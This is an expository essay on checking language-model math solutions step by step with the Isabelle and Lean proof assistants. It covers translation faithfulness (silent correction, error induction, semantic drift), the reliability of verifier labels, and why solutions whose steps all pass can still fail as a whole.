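Ordinary solutions also contain sentences that don't fit the format, however well a model translates them. Hu and colleagues use the example of proving that the two smallest positive solutions of 14u ≡ 46 (mod 100) have an average of 64. The congruence means that 14u and 46 differ by a multiple of 100. The table paraphrases the published solution and gives the changes Hu and colleagues made.

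| Sentence | Change |
|---|---|
| 14, 46 and 100 are all even, so 7u ≡ 23 (mod 50) has the same solutions. | none |
| Make sure you see why. | deleted |
| Multiplying by 7 gives 49u ≡ 161 (mod 50), again with the same solutions, since multiplying by 7⁻¹ undoes it. | now follows the sentence below |
| 7⁻¹ exists modulo 50, because 7 and 50 have no common factor. | now precedes the sentence above |
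| So −u ≡ 11, and u ≡ −11 (mod 50). | none |
| This is the set of solutions to the original congruence. | deleted |
| The two smallest positive solutions are 39 and 89. | none |
| Their average is 64. | none |

"Make sure you see why" is an instruction to the reader, so it contains nothing to prove. The sentence about 7⁻¹ does claim that some number times 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 50. (The number is 43, since 7 × 43 = 301.) But it gives the reason after the conclusion, which is acceptable in English, while StepProof lets a step use only what precedes it.

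The other deletion is more debatable. "This is the set of solutions" can be formalized, although Hu and colleagues say it can't. It means that, for every integer u, 14u leaves a remainder of 46 on division by 100 exactly when u leaves a remainder of 39 on division by 50, which Main can express. The proof needs this statement to rule out a positive solution smaller than 39. But a translator has to work out what "this" refers to, and a small model may well fail.

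The choice of types also matters. If the translator makes u a natural number, which seems reasonable for a problem about positive solutions, then −u and −11 have no meaning and the fifth sentence in the table fails.

Hu and colleagues made similar edits to the solutions to 100 number theory problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The number of fully verified solutions rose from 6 to 12. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the standard error of their difference is about 4 percentage points, so a rise of 6 points could easily be chance.

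Both runs used the same 100 problems, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many results changed in each direction. If the original six all passed again and six more joined them, the evidence is fairly good, because six changes would all go the same way by chance only about one time in 32. If two of the six stopped passing and eight others started, the evidence is weaker, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in nine. The published figures don't show which happened.

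After editing, 88 of the 100 solutions were still not fully verified, and the number with no verified step fell only from 35 to 32.

It is a little surprising that this number is so low to begin with. On GSM8K, where the problems are much easier, the same small model verified nothing in half of the solutions even after ten attempts. One possible reason is that number theory is mostly about whole numbers, which Main contains. Competition solutions may also have more steps, and so more chances for at least one to pass.

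Editing sentences doesn't help much when an argument isn't a simple sequence of claims. For example, "Suppose that √2 is rational" introduces an assumption rather than a claim. The assumption holds within a block of the proof, which a later sentence has to close by reaching a contradiction. A proof by cases needs one block for each case. A model that translates one sentence at a time has to track which blocks are open, and Hu and colleagues report that translating the whole proof at once captures this structure better.

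### A smaller proof language

Some of these demands come from Isar's design, so researchers could change the language instead of the solutions. Xu and colleagues argue that Isar suits human readers but is needlessly hard for models. Its designers wanted proofs to read like mathematical prose, so it has many connecting words with slightly different effects. "Also" and "finally" join a chain of equations or inequalities, while "moreover" and "ultimately" collect facts for a later step, though the two pairs mean nearly the same thing in English. Isar also has several ways to write the same argument, which leaves fewer training examples of each.

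Their replacement, MiniLang, has five core commands where Isar has more than 29, plus eight for common operations such as induction and three for compatibility with Isar. The main command is HAVE, which introduces a claim. In the proof about √2, where "dvd" means "divides", one of the steps looks like this:

```
HAVE D: "2 dvd m" END WITH C
```

The step claims that m is even, and C refers to the previous step, which established that m² is even. Each claim has a name, and later steps refer to it by that name instead of using words like "then" or "this". END calls an improved version of Sledgehammer, so the model doesn't choose a proof method. The names after WITH are hints about which facts to try. If the model names a fact that doesn't exist, MiniLang ignores the hint, whereas Isar would report an error.

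Nobody had written proofs in MiniLang, so Xu and colleagues built a program that translates them from Isar. It converted 85% of the proofs in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a large public collection. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on each language and tested them on PISA, a set of 2,962 theorems from the archive. The table gives the share of theorems that one of the models, DeepSeek-Prover-Base, proved at the first attempt.

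| Language | Without the improved Sledgehammer | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Isar | 40.2% | 63.9% |
| MiniLang | 35.5% | 69.1% |

Switching from plain Isar to MiniLang with Sledgehammer improves results by 29 points. Adding the same automation to Isar gives almost 24 of those points, so the language itself accounts for about five. Only about one of the five comes from fewer syntax errors. The rest comes from proofs that are more often right, which suggests that simpler notation also helps models with the argument.

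Without the automation, MiniLang does worse than Isar. MiniLang applies each method to one open goal at a time, so the model has to keep count of the remaining goals. In 37% of the failures, the model stopped too early. In Isar, a model can often prove all the remaining goals with a single "auto".

These tests measured whether models could prove whole theorems. MiniLang is attractive for checking single steps, since a true claim wouldn't fail just because the model cited the wrong fact. But the names after WITH are only suggestions, and Sledgehammer may use any earlier claim in the proof. If a checker had assumed a false step, as FoVer does with Betty's total of 90 dollars, a strong prover would be more likely to find the contradiction and accept everything that follows.

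### A language closer to textbooks

*Verifiable Auto-Formalization of Mathematics Using a Relaxed Natural Formal Language* (Hui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces a language between English and the formal proof. A model writes lines such as "We have f(x) = f(-x)" or "It suffices to prove" followed by a claim. The language has a fixed grammar, so a program can read it, but the model may leave some meanings unspecified. Later stages settle these meanings with rules where possible and a language model otherwise.

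For example, |x| can mean the absolute value of a number or the size of a set. The model can write |x| without specifying which. A program then collects clues about x from the rest of the proof. If more than one reading is still possible, the program asks a language model to choose one of them. The language model can choose wrongly, but only from those readings.

Variables are harder because a line containing x may be about one particular number or about every number. In a solution to a 1999 Olympiad problem, one line gives f(x) = (c + 1)/2 − x²/2, and the next concludes that f(x) = f(−x). The conclusion follows only if the first line holds for every x, since otherwise that line gives no information about f at −x. A language model has to identify which reading the author intended, and a program then checks that the model's annotations cover the variables and that the model has changed nothing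 else in the proof.

The language also has a form for problems that begin with "Find all". A model proposes the set of solutions, and the system has to prove that something belongs to the set if and only if it satisfies the original condition. Hu and colleagues deleted the sentence that stated this equivalence for 14u ≡ 46 (mod 100).

Once the meanings are fixed, a program turns the proof into a list of obligations. Writing Γ for what is available so far and G for the goal, the rule for a step "We have P" is

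gaps(Γ ⊢ G; P, rest) = {Γ ⊢ P} ∪ gaps(Γ, P ⊢ G; rest)

The local obligation of each step is that P follows from Γ, and the rest of the proof may then use P. At the end of the proof, the program adds one more obligation, that G follows from everything collected by then.

Hui and colleagues tested how well models could write the language, using 3,600 problems from a textbook on mathematical analysis. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, produced a usable translation at the first attempt for 44.4% of them, and for 70.3% when it could reason in writing first. Many of its failures came from using more familiar notation, such as LaTeX. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 of the large model's successful translations. The small model succeeded 83.6% of the time on the remaining problems. These were probably harder than average, since the large model had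 succeeded on all 2,000 that were removed, so the comparison if anything understates the small model's lead.

A translation counted as a success if it led to well-defined obligations, whether or not anyone could prove them. The results therefore show that models can learn to write the language, but give little evidence of how many steps the system could verify. The evaluation also did not include a comparison with models translating the same problems into Isar. The system proves its obligations with its own solvers, not with Isabelle's kernel, so using it to check steps in Isabelle would require another translation.

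### Everyday sentences

The demands grow considerably when the sentences aren't about mathematics. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, used Isabelle/HOL to check explanations of ordinary inferences. In one example, the premise is that a woman is playing the violin, the conclusion is that a woman is playing an instrument, and the explanation is that a violin is an instrument. Leaving out some details about her smile and the background, the formal version is roughly this:

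```
axiomatization where
  explanation_1: "∀v. Violin v ⟶ Instrument v"

theorem hypothesis:
  assumes asm: "Woman w ∧ Violin v ∧ Playing e
    ∧ Agent e w ∧ Patient e v"
  shows "∃w i e. Woman w ∧ Instrument i ∧ Playing e
    ∧ Agent e w ∧ Patient e i"
```

The variable e stands for an event, the playing. "Agent" connects the event to whoever does it and "Patient" to whatever it is done to. Linguists developed this notation, and it lets a translator keep track of who did what in a long sentence. No library defines "Woman" or "Playing", so the model must introduce every word itself and use it consistently. The prompt in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* also requires separate types for entities and events, so that Isabelle can reject a formula that treats a violin as an event.

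The keyword "axiomatization" makes Isabelle accept the explanation as true, so the check shows only that the conclusion follows from the explanation. People who read the explanations that passed found a few false ones, such as "all tetrapods have four limbs", which is wrong about snakes.

When a mathematical step skips something obvious, simp can often supply it, but there is no comparable library of facts about everyday matters. In a later example, the premise is that a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench, the explanation adds that they are at the park, and the conclusion is that there are people outside. Isabelle can't prove the conclusion because no axiom states that men and women are people or that someone at a park is outside.

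Quan and colleagues had the model rewrite the explanation whenever the proof failed, for up to ten rounds. With GPT-4, the share of explanations that passed rose from 36% to 84% on e-SNLI, where each explanation is one sentence, and from 2% to 37% on WorldTree, where science explanations have up to 16 sentences. As with the edited number theory solutions, the text that passed was often a revision of the original.

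Translating the explanations into Isabelle was a large part of the difficulty. Only 7% of the e-SNLI explanations passed Isabelle's check when Llama 2 70B, an older open model, handled every step. The figure rose to 65% when GPT-4 did the translation and Llama 2 did the rest.

In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) improved the translation by having the model first identify the subject, verb and object of each sentence. They also added separate rounds for repairing syntax, for finding contradictory axioms by trying to prove "False", and for checking whether words like "all" and "some" had been translated correctly. With DeepSeek-V3, another open model, 95% of the e-SNLI explanations eventually passed, compared with 69% with the earlier system. On WorldTree, 73% passed, compared with 31%.

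They then removed some of these rounds to see what each contributed. Without the syntax repair, the pass rates with DeepSeek-V3 fell by 18 to 27 points. Without the check on "all" and "some", they changed by at most three points and rose on two of the three datasets. But when people read samples of 100 translations, the share with such an error was 6 to 10 points higher without this check. Isabelle rejects a formula with a missing bracket, but it can't detect that a well-formed formula uses "all animals" where the sentence meant "some".

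## What does a pass or a fail say about the step?

Isabelle's verdict on a step can be misleading, because Isabelle can accept the formal line that represents a wrong step or reject the line that represents a right one.

| | Isabelle accepts the line | Isabelle rejects the line |
|---|---|---|
| The step is right | Correct verdict | False rejection: the proof method was too weak, a fact was missing, time ran out, or the line differs in meaning from the step |
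| The step is wrong | False acceptance: the line differs in meaning from the step, or its premises contradict each other | Correct verdict |

Most steps in a decent solution are right, so a pass is much more reliable than a fail. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 steps are right, and that Isabelle accepts 70% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 630 right steps and 10 wrong ones, so more than 98% of the accepted steps are right. But it rejects 270 right steps and 90 wrong ones, so three quarters of the rejected steps are also right. These numbers are invented, but 70% isn't pessimistic. StepProof verified fewer than half of the steps in an average correct GSM8K solution, even with ten retries.

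### Why right steps fail

For all real numbers a and b, 2ab ≤ a² + b², because (a − b)² is never negative and multiplying it out gives the inequality. But if a model writes `have "2 * a * b ≤ a^2 + b^2" by simp`, the line fails. Simp rewrites what is already in the formula, and (a − b)² isn't there. Isabelle's library contains the inequality as a lemma, but simp uses it only if the line names it. If the model doesn't supply the name, Isabelle rejects a step that many textbooks would state without explanation.

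A step can also fail because the check runs out of time. Simp can run forever, for example if one of its rules replaces f x with g x and another replaces g x with f x. A program that checks thousands of steps has to stop such runs, and if it records only passes and fails, a stopped run looks the same as a false claim.

### The claim and its justification

A step can fail because of its claim or its justification. FoVer runs the line exactly as the model wrote it, so it tests "by simp" as well as the claim. A checker could instead keep the claim, discard the justification, and use Sledgehammer to look for another one. The inequality above would then very probably pass, because Sledgehammer searches the library for relevant lemmas.

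This also changes what a pass means. In the square-root exercise, the claim that the root is x − 1 fails if its line cites x < 2 instead of 1 < x. Sledgehammer would find 1 < x among the theorem's assumptions and accept the claim. Accepting it is better for someone who wants to know whether the claim is true, but someone checking the model's reasoning may want to know that the model gave the wrong reason.

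A strong prover can also fill in too much of the argument. If a model goes straight from the question to the answer, Sledgehammer may find the whole argument by itself, and the pass then shows only that the answer is right and fairly easy to prove. One way to limit this is to restrict which facts the prover may use. *ProofFlow*, a method for translating proofs, first maps which steps depend on which earlier ones and then formalizes each step as a separate lemma. If the lemma assumes only the earlier steps the author relied on, the check tests that particular inference whichever method the prover uses.

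A second attempt seems to need little extra computation. FoVer's theorem-proving data contains about 10,000 steps labeled "incorrect". If Sledgehammer ran for 30 seconds on each, 40 parallel processes would finish in about two hours.

### Telling a false claim from an unproved one

Even Sledgehammer fails to prove many true claims. To show that a claim is false, a checker needs a counterexample, and Isabelle has two tools that search for one.

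Quickcheck evaluates the claim for many specific values. If a model writes 3ab ≤ a² + b², Quickcheck can try a = b = 1, get 3 ≤ 2, and report those values. This works only for claims that a computer can evaluate. Nitpick handles more abstract claims, such as ones about arbitrary sets and functions. It translates the negation of the claim into a large formula of true-or-false variables, then uses a solver to search for a small finite case where the assumptions hold and the claim doesn't.

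Either tool can fail to find a counterexample even though the claim is false. Both normally search small cases first and give up after a while, so they may miss a counterexample that needs large numbers. Nitpick is also limited by its finite worlds. Consider the claim that if a function from a collection to itself never takes the same value twice, it must reach every member of the collection. This is true of every finite collection, so a search through finite worlds won't refute it. But it is false of the natural numbers, because the function that adds 1 never takes the same value twice and never reaches 0.

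The search for counterexamples also needs the right assumptions. If the checker gives it only x < 2, then x = 0 is a counterexample to the claim that the root is x − 1. This shows that the cited fact isn't enough to prove the claim, but the claim is still true in the exercise, where x is greater than 1.

Word problems allow a simpler test because their assumptions usually fix every quantity. In the wallet problem, the total is 95, so Isabelle can prove that it isn't 90. A checker could therefore negate each rejected claim and run simp again with only the theorem's assumptions. If simp proves the negation and the assumptions don't contradict each other, the claim is false. If simp proves neither the claim nor its negation, the checker labels the step "unknown" instead of "incorrect".

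### How accurate are FoVer's labels?

Kamoi and colleagues describe FoVer's labels as accurate, and FoVer is the only method they mark as accurate when comparing it with other ways of producing training data. They say the verification tool outputs "correct" if the step is correct and "incorrect" otherwise.

FoVer's "correct" labels are mostly well supported. Each one means that Isabelle proved the formal claim from the facts it received, though those facts may include a false earlier step. The "incorrect" labels are less well supported, since each means only that the model's own justification failed. FoVer doesn't try a second method, look for a counterexample or test the negation. Kamoi and colleagues also don't report comparing a sample of the labels with human judgments.

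I would still guess false rejections are fairly rare in this dataset, because its problems are at grade-school level, the assumptions give numbers for nearly everything, and simp is good at arithmetic with known numbers. In harder mathematics, where many true steps look like 2ab ≤ a² + b², the same procedure would label a lot of good steps "incorrect".

### Simon's age

A formal claim can also be true when the step it represents is wrong. FoVer's age problem contains this kind of mistake, though in the theorem rather than in the translation of a step. The theorem gives Jorge's age in 2005 as 16 and makes Simon 24 years older. The problem evidently asks for Simon's age in 2010, which is 16 + 24 + 5 = 45.

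The formal theorem calculates Simon's age in 2010 from his current age. It sets Jorge's current age to 33, so the present year is 2022 and Simon is 33 + 24 = 57. Adding 2010 − 2022, or −12, to 57 would give Simon's age in 2010. The model that translated the problem mistakenly added 2010 − 2022 + 2005 instead and stated the goal as 50. The table gives the result in both kinds of arithmetic.

| Arithmetic | 2010 − 2022 | With 2005 added | Simon's age in 2010 |
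|---|---|---|---|
| Isabelle's natural numbers | 0 | 2005 | 57 + 2005 = 2062 |
| Ordinary integers | −12 | 1993 | 57 + 1993 = 2050 |

The goal of 50 is false on either reading, and it isn't the answer to the original question either.

FoVer rightly labels the early steps about current ages "correct". It gives the same label to a later step that calculates Simon's age in 2010 as 57 + (2010 − 2022 + 2005), which is wrong in the original word problem because ages aren't calculated that way. Isabelle accepts the step because the formal theorem assumes the same formula, so the label is accurate only for the theorem.

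Deleting the stray 2005 wouldn't be enough to fix the theorem. In natural numbers, 2010 − 2022 is 0, so 57 + (2010 − 2022) is 57, and Isabelle would reject a model's correct answer of 45 and accept 57. The brackets make no difference in ordinary arithmetic, but without them Isabelle would work from left to right, get 2067 − 2022 = 45, and accept the correct answer.

### Testing translators on wrong steps

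In FoVer, only the theorem is translated. When the solution is in English, every step has to be translated, and each translation can change the meaning. *FaithformBench*, a test by Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (August 2026), measured how often this happens, using Lean, another proof assistant, instead of Isabelle.

They distinguish three ways in which a well-formed translation can be unfaithful:

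- Error induction: the step is valid, but the formal statement is false.
- Silent correction: the step is invalid, but the formal statement is true.
- Semantic drift: the formal statement is true or false as it should be, but it still has a different meaning from the step.

Drift is the hardest to detect. In an extreme case, a translator could turn every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1. The checker's verdicts would all be correct, although the formal statements would contain almost nothing of the original mathematics.

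A prover can detect the other two if one knows in advance whether the step is valid. Cornish and colleagues therefore started with 1,179 solutions from ProcessBench that human experts had found free of errors. They had GPT-5.2 split these into steps and identify which earlier steps each one depends on, then removed steps that only introduce notation, leaving 12,784. GPT-5.2 then made a corrupted version of each step by changing a number, a sign or a condition to make it false but still plausible.

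Three language models judged that 97.8% of the corruptions had worked. Human annotators labelled 219 of the corruptions and agreed with GPT-5.2's judgments 95.9% of the time. Excluding the corruptions that hadn't worked changed the main results by at most one percentage point.

Each translator turned both versions into Lean, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs, tried to prove each formal statement and its negation. Cornish and colleagues combined the results into a lower bound on unfaithfulness:

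UFLB = ½ FNR + ½ FPR + AFFR

FNR is the share of valid steps whose translation the prover refuted, which indicates error induction. FPR is the share of corrupted steps whose translation it proved, which indicates silent correction. AFFR is the share of all steps, valid or corrupted, for which the translator produced no usable statement. FNR and FPR are halved because each covers half of the steps. The result is a lower bound because it leaves out semantic drift and any bad translation that the prover could neither prove nor refute.

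The combined bound can be misleading for checking steps. If one translator has an FNR of 2%, an FPR of 50% and an AFFR of 5%, its bound is 1 + 25 + 5 = 31%. If a second has rates of 10%, 20% and 20%, its bound is 5 + 10 + 20 = 35%. The first has the lower bound, but it turns half of the wrong steps into true statements.

The actual results have a similar pattern. Four of the translators, Goedel, StepFun, Kimina and Herald, are models with 7 or 8 billion parameters trained specially for translation into Lean. Goedel had the lowest overall bound, followed by StepFun and then, by a wider gap, Kimina and Herald. Goedel also had the lowest FNR, and it was the only one of the four to produce a usable statement more than 90% of the time on the three harder problem sets. But it also had the highest rate of silent correction on those sets. All four had high rates of silent correction on GSM8K.

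The other four were large general-purpose models: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen Plus. All had lower rates of silent correction than the specialized translators. Claude and Gemini had the lowest overall bounds and beat Goedel on every problem set. Claude had the most provable translations of valid steps, and Gemini had the most refutable translations of corrupted ones.

However, the prompt for the general models included worked examples of false statements translated as written and an instruction not to correct mathematical errors. Their advantage may come partly from this prompt and partly from their much greater size.

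### Different routes to a true statement

The published examples show several ways in which translation turns a wrong step into a true statement. The term "silent correction" suggests only one of them, in which the translator notices the mistake and fixes it.

| Wrong step | Formal statement | Why it is true |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 54 = 118 | 2 × 54 = 108 | StepFun replaced the wrong number. |
| The segment is 12 units long (it is 13). | 12 = 12 | GPT-5.2 left out the segment. |
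| 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | the same equation, for natural numbers n | Qwen Plus chose a type in which both sides round down to 0. |
| Since 3ˣ = 5, 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (it is 45). | the same claim, for a natural number x | Kimina chose a type in which 3ˣ is never 5, so anything follows. |
| Change is the amount paid plus the total cost. | this equation, with itself as an assumption | Claude Opus 4.7 assumed the conclusion. |

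Only StepFun's translation is a correction in the ordinary sense. The last example is somewhat debatable, because its sentence can be read as a definition of "change", which a translator would normally put among the assumptions. A step checker would show all five the same way, as steps that passed.

Error induction often happens because a translator leaves out a condition that the solution relies on. In one valid step, the roots a, b and c of x³ + 3x − 1 have sum 0 and product 1, so a³ + b³ + c³ = 3. Herald kept only the condition on the product. The resulting statement is false, because 1, −1 and −1 also have product 1, but their cubes add up to −1. In the work of Jiang and colleagues, Codex made the same kind of error in Isabelle when it translated a greatest common divisor into ordered pairs.

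### Why the best specialized translator repairs the most mistakes

Cornish and colleagues think that Goedel's silent corrections are probably a side effect of its training. Developers train these translators to produce correct Lean, mostly from correct mathematics, so the training rarely rewards preserving a mistake. Translating a valid step also requires some guesswork, because the sentence may not specify that x is a real number or that a denominator isn't zero. A translator that is good at inferring what the writer probably meant can also replace a mistaken statement with the one the writer should have made.

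Some of the difference in FPR between Herald and Goedel could be due to Herald's failed translations rather than greater faithfulness. FPR is calculated over all corrupted steps, including those for which the translator produced nothing usable. Herald failed in this way most often, so it had fewer chances to turn a wrong step into a provable statement.

That can't be the whole explanation, because a second experiment changed Goedel's behavior but not how often it failed. Cornish and colleagues corrupted the steps again with a simple program that mostly changed the last number or swapped an operator. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of corrupted steps with provable translations.

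| Translator | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel | +2.0 | +10.8 | +10.8 | +8.8 |
| StepFun | +2.0 | +5.0 | +3.3 | +3.6 |
| Kimina | +1.7 | +0.8 | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| Herald | −1.8 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +1.1 |

Cornish and colleagues conclude that cruder errors are easier for a strong translator to detect and fix. This seems more likely to explain most of Goedel's increase than the fact that the program sometimes leaves a step true, for instance by changing "17 is odd" to "13 is odd". True steps should raise the numbers for every translator that can handle such steps, and Kimina's numbers hardly changed.

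### What carries over to Isabelle

The definitions and the test would work in Isabelle with few changes, since they require only a formal statement and a prover that can try to prove the statement and its negation. The rates don't carry over directly, because the specialized translators write Lean and the general models may be better or worse at Isabelle than at Lean.

Some mistakes would also have different results in Isabelle and Lean. Division is safer in Isabelle because the ordinary division sign doesn't apply to natural numbers, so the equation that Qwen Plus translated would cause a type error unless the translator wrote "div". Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0 in both systems, so Simon's problem would be equally wrong in Lean.

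A translator can silently correct a wrong step, but not when the model writes its steps directly in Isar, as in FoVer. Even then, the theorem may still be wrong, as Simon's was. The risk of silent correction is greater in StepProof, which translates every sentence. Its tests used only correct solutions, so they couldn't reveal such corrections.

Retries help a correct step pass after a bad translation, but they also make a wrong step more likely to pass. Suppose that a step is wrong and that each translation has a 5% chance of silently correcting it. Faithful translations fail, so the system keeps trying until an unfaithful one passes or it runs out of retries. With a first attempt and up to ten retries, the chance that a translation passes is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%, if the attempts are independent.

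### Attempts to keep translations faithful

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to correct errors, but the general models were given this instruction and still produced most of the examples in the table above. Cornish and colleagues suggest training translators on invalid steps so that they learn to preserve mistakes, but haven't tested this.

Mechanical tests can catch some faults. Zhou and colleagues try to prove "False" from the assumptions, which would expose Kimina's claim about 3ˣ = 5. This test wouldn't catch 12 = 12 or a corrected product, because neither involves a contradiction.

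*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, takes another approach. A model formalizes a sentence, turns the result back into ordinary language, and formalizes that. A formal tool then checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. If they aren't, the system looks for the stage that went wrong and tries to repair it. The tests used two Texas legal codes, not mathematics. The method can miss a wrong step if the first translation corrects it. For example, if that translation changes 118 to 108, the sentence that comes back contains 108, and so does the second formal version. The two formal versions match, so the correction goes unnoticed unless something also compares the new sentence with the original.

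Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, test a formal statement by checking what it implies and what implies it. On a test set of English statements paired with Lean translations, their method detected 89.6% of the unfaithful translations with a false-alarm rate of 3.0%, while a language-model judge detected 63.3%. This is encouraging, but any such method requires knowing what the English sentence should imply, which is part of what was in doubt.

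Language models can also compare the informal and formal texts directly. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 460 mathematical statements with Lean translations and the relevant context, and asked them to match the corresponding parts and mark the unfaithful ones. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, correctly judged whether a whole translation was faithful 93.1% of the time, averaged over faithful and unfaithful translations. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the unfaithful translations, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects.

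The first number matters more for deciding whether to trust a pass, since a single defect is enough to make the verdict doubtful. But step checkers may not always supply the context that Astra had in this test. Feng and colleagues also removed the surrounding text from some items, which left 85 translations that could be faithful or unfaithful depending on the missing information. Astra labeled only 28.2% of these undecidable and gave a definite answer for the rest. A sentence taken out of a solution can be ambiguous in the same way if an earlier sentence specified whether n was an integer or a real number.

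People aren't fully reliable judges either. *Ground False* (An, Min and colleagues, 2026) audited 367 formal statements that the creators of ProofNet, a benchmark of university mathematics, had supplied as reference answers. It found that 104 were false and another 100 were unfaithful but not false, 56% in total.

Sometimes a bad translation is discovered only when someone tries to use it. A comment in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive, a record of discussions among Lean users, describes a wrongly formalized lemma that was suspiciously easy to prove. An automatic tool might not detect that warning sign, but the mistake would have shown up when the project tried to apply the lemma elsewhere. In a step checker, the failure would probably occur at the later step that needed the lemma, even though the mistake was in the translation of the earlier step.

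## Why can every step pass and the whole solution still fail?

When every step of a solution passes and every translation is faithful, the solution is usually correct. It can still fail, because its correctness also depends on how the steps fit together, which a step check doesn't test.

### From the steps to the theorem

The link between the steps and the theorem is the cut rule, a formal version of the way mathematicians use lemmas. If A follows from Γ, and B follows from Γ and A together, then B follows from Γ alone:

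from Γ ⊢ A and Γ, A ⊢ B, infer Γ ⊢ B

The rule is valid because both A and "A implies B" follow from Γ.

In the square-root exercise, let P1 be the claim that the root is x − 1, P2 the claim that the absolute value is 2 − x, and P3 the claim that the sum is 1. The local obligations are:

```
Γ ⊢ P1
Γ, P1 ⊢ P2
Γ, P1, P2 ⊢ P3
```

The last line uses P2. Since P2 follows from Γ and P1, a cut gives Γ, P1 ⊢ P3. Since P1 follows from Γ, another cut gives Γ ⊢ P3. P3 is the goal, so the theorem holds.

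The same argument works for any number of steps. Each cut removes one intermediate claim from the left of the last obligation, so with n steps, n − 1 cuts leave Γ ⊢ P(n). If P(n) is the goal, the goal follows from the premises.

This also means that a full set of passes proves more than each pass does alone. A single pass can rest on contradictory premises, as when Betty's false total of 90 dollars made `missing = 7` provable. But if every obligation holds, every claim follows from Γ, so the claims can't contradict Γ or each other unless Γ contradicts itself. In Betty's case, the check on the false total fails, so the solution doesn't pass every step.

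### Where the argument breaks down

The cuts prove the theorem only if the last step is the goal and everything to the left of ⊢ is a premise or an earlier step that passed. Solutions often add other assumptions there by writing "suppose" or "let". Such an assumption A has no obligation of its own, so no cut can remove it. The argument then ends with Γ, A ⊢ G instead of Γ ⊢ G, where G is the goal.

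Here are some small solutions in which every written step is right:

| Fault | What the steps prove | What the problem asked for |
|---|---|---|
| The last step misses the goal | Betty has 95 dollars in total | how much more Betty needs |
| A case is missing | x² ≥ x if x ≥ 1 or x ≤ 0 | x² ≥ x for every real x |
| A variable escapes its scope | for each integer n, some integer is greater than n | some integer is greater than every integer n |
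| An assumption remains | A, if A | A |
| The theorem is mistranslated | Simon was 57 in 2010 | Simon's age in 2010, which was 45 |

The first and simplest fault is that the proof never reaches the required conclusion. If the wallet proof stopped after its sixth line, all six lines would pass, but the question would still be unanswered. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) lists "wrong conclusions" among the errors that models make in formal proofs. In some cases, a valid proof derives something other than what the problem required. In others, an inference inside the proof yields a different formula from the one the model expected.

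In Isar, the keyword "show" guards against this. *Theory Proof*, the chapter on proofs in Isabelle's reference manual, explains that after proving the claim in a "show" line, Isabelle tries to use it to settle an open goal, which fails if the claim doesn't match a goal. A checker that treats every line of a solution as a "have" skips this test.

The solution with the missing case is meant to prove that x² ≥ x for every real x. If x ≥ 1, multiplying both sides by x gives x² ≥ x. If x ≤ 0, then x² ≥ 0 ≥ x. Both arguments are correct, but the theorem is false because the square of 1/2 is 1/4. Combining the cases would require one more obligation, that every real number is at least 1 or at most 0. A step checker would reject this false claim, but the solution doesn't include it.

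People who grade proofs therefore have to look for missing claims. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a set of tests on advanced proofs, has an error type called "incomplete argument", which covers both missing cases and proofs that stop before their conclusion. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a collection of model solutions with human labels on each step, tells its annotators to count an uncovered case as an error. If a model writes that the second case is similar to the first, the annotators must check that the first argument also works for the second case.

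The fault with the variable is a little harder to see. In the solution, n is any integer and m is n + 1. Then m > n, so some integer is greater than n, and n was arbitrary. Every step is right for a fixed n, but m depends on n, so the steps prove only that each integer has a greater one. They don't prove that some integer is greater than every integer, which is false because that integer would have to be greater than itself.

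Isabelle handles this correctly. When it moves a result out of the block where n was fixed, it puts "for every n" in front of the entire result, which gives "for every n, there is an m greater than n". The goal has the two phrases in the opposite order, so the result doesn't match it.

A whole-solution check rejects all of these except the mistranslated theorem.

### An assumption that never goes away

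Kamoi and colleagues give an example of the remaining fault. The facts are B, B → C and C → A, and the task is to prove A. A model writes:

1. B and B → C give C.
2. Assume A.
3. A gives the hypothesis, which is therefore proved.

The answer is right, since A follows from C and C → A. But the solution never uses C → A and instead assumes what it was supposed to prove.

Step checks don't detect this. Line 1 is a valid inference. Line 2 is an assumption, so there is nothing to prove. For line 3, the checker tests whether A follows from the earlier lines, which it does because A is one of them. The test doesn't distinguish between claims that have been derived and claims that have only been assumed.

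In terms of the cut rule, the solution establishes Γ, A ⊢ A, which holds for any Γ and A. If we removed C → A from the facts, every line would still pass, even though A would no longer follow, because B and C could be true while A was false. A model could use the same three lines to "prove" that A is false by replacing A with "not A".

Some checks of the whole solution would also miss the fault. An automatic solver can test whether the facts imply A without looking at the solution's steps. Here the facts do imply A, so a checker that ran only this test would accept the solution. To find the fault, a checker has to follow the written proof and track which assumptions are still open at the end.

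Isabelle does this. The solution looks like this in Isar:

```
theorem example:
  assumes f1: "B" and f2: "B ⟶ C" and f3: "C ⟶ A"
  shows "A"
proof -
  have "C" using f1 f2 by simp
  assume "A"
  then show "A" by simp
qed
```

Simp can prove the claim in the "show" line because "then" passes it the assumption A. The line fails when Isabelle tries to use the result to settle the goal. A result that depends on an assumption becomes conditional on it when it leaves the proof, so Isabelle has "A implies A" where the goal is A. An assumption introduced with "assume" must match a condition in the goal, and this goal has none.

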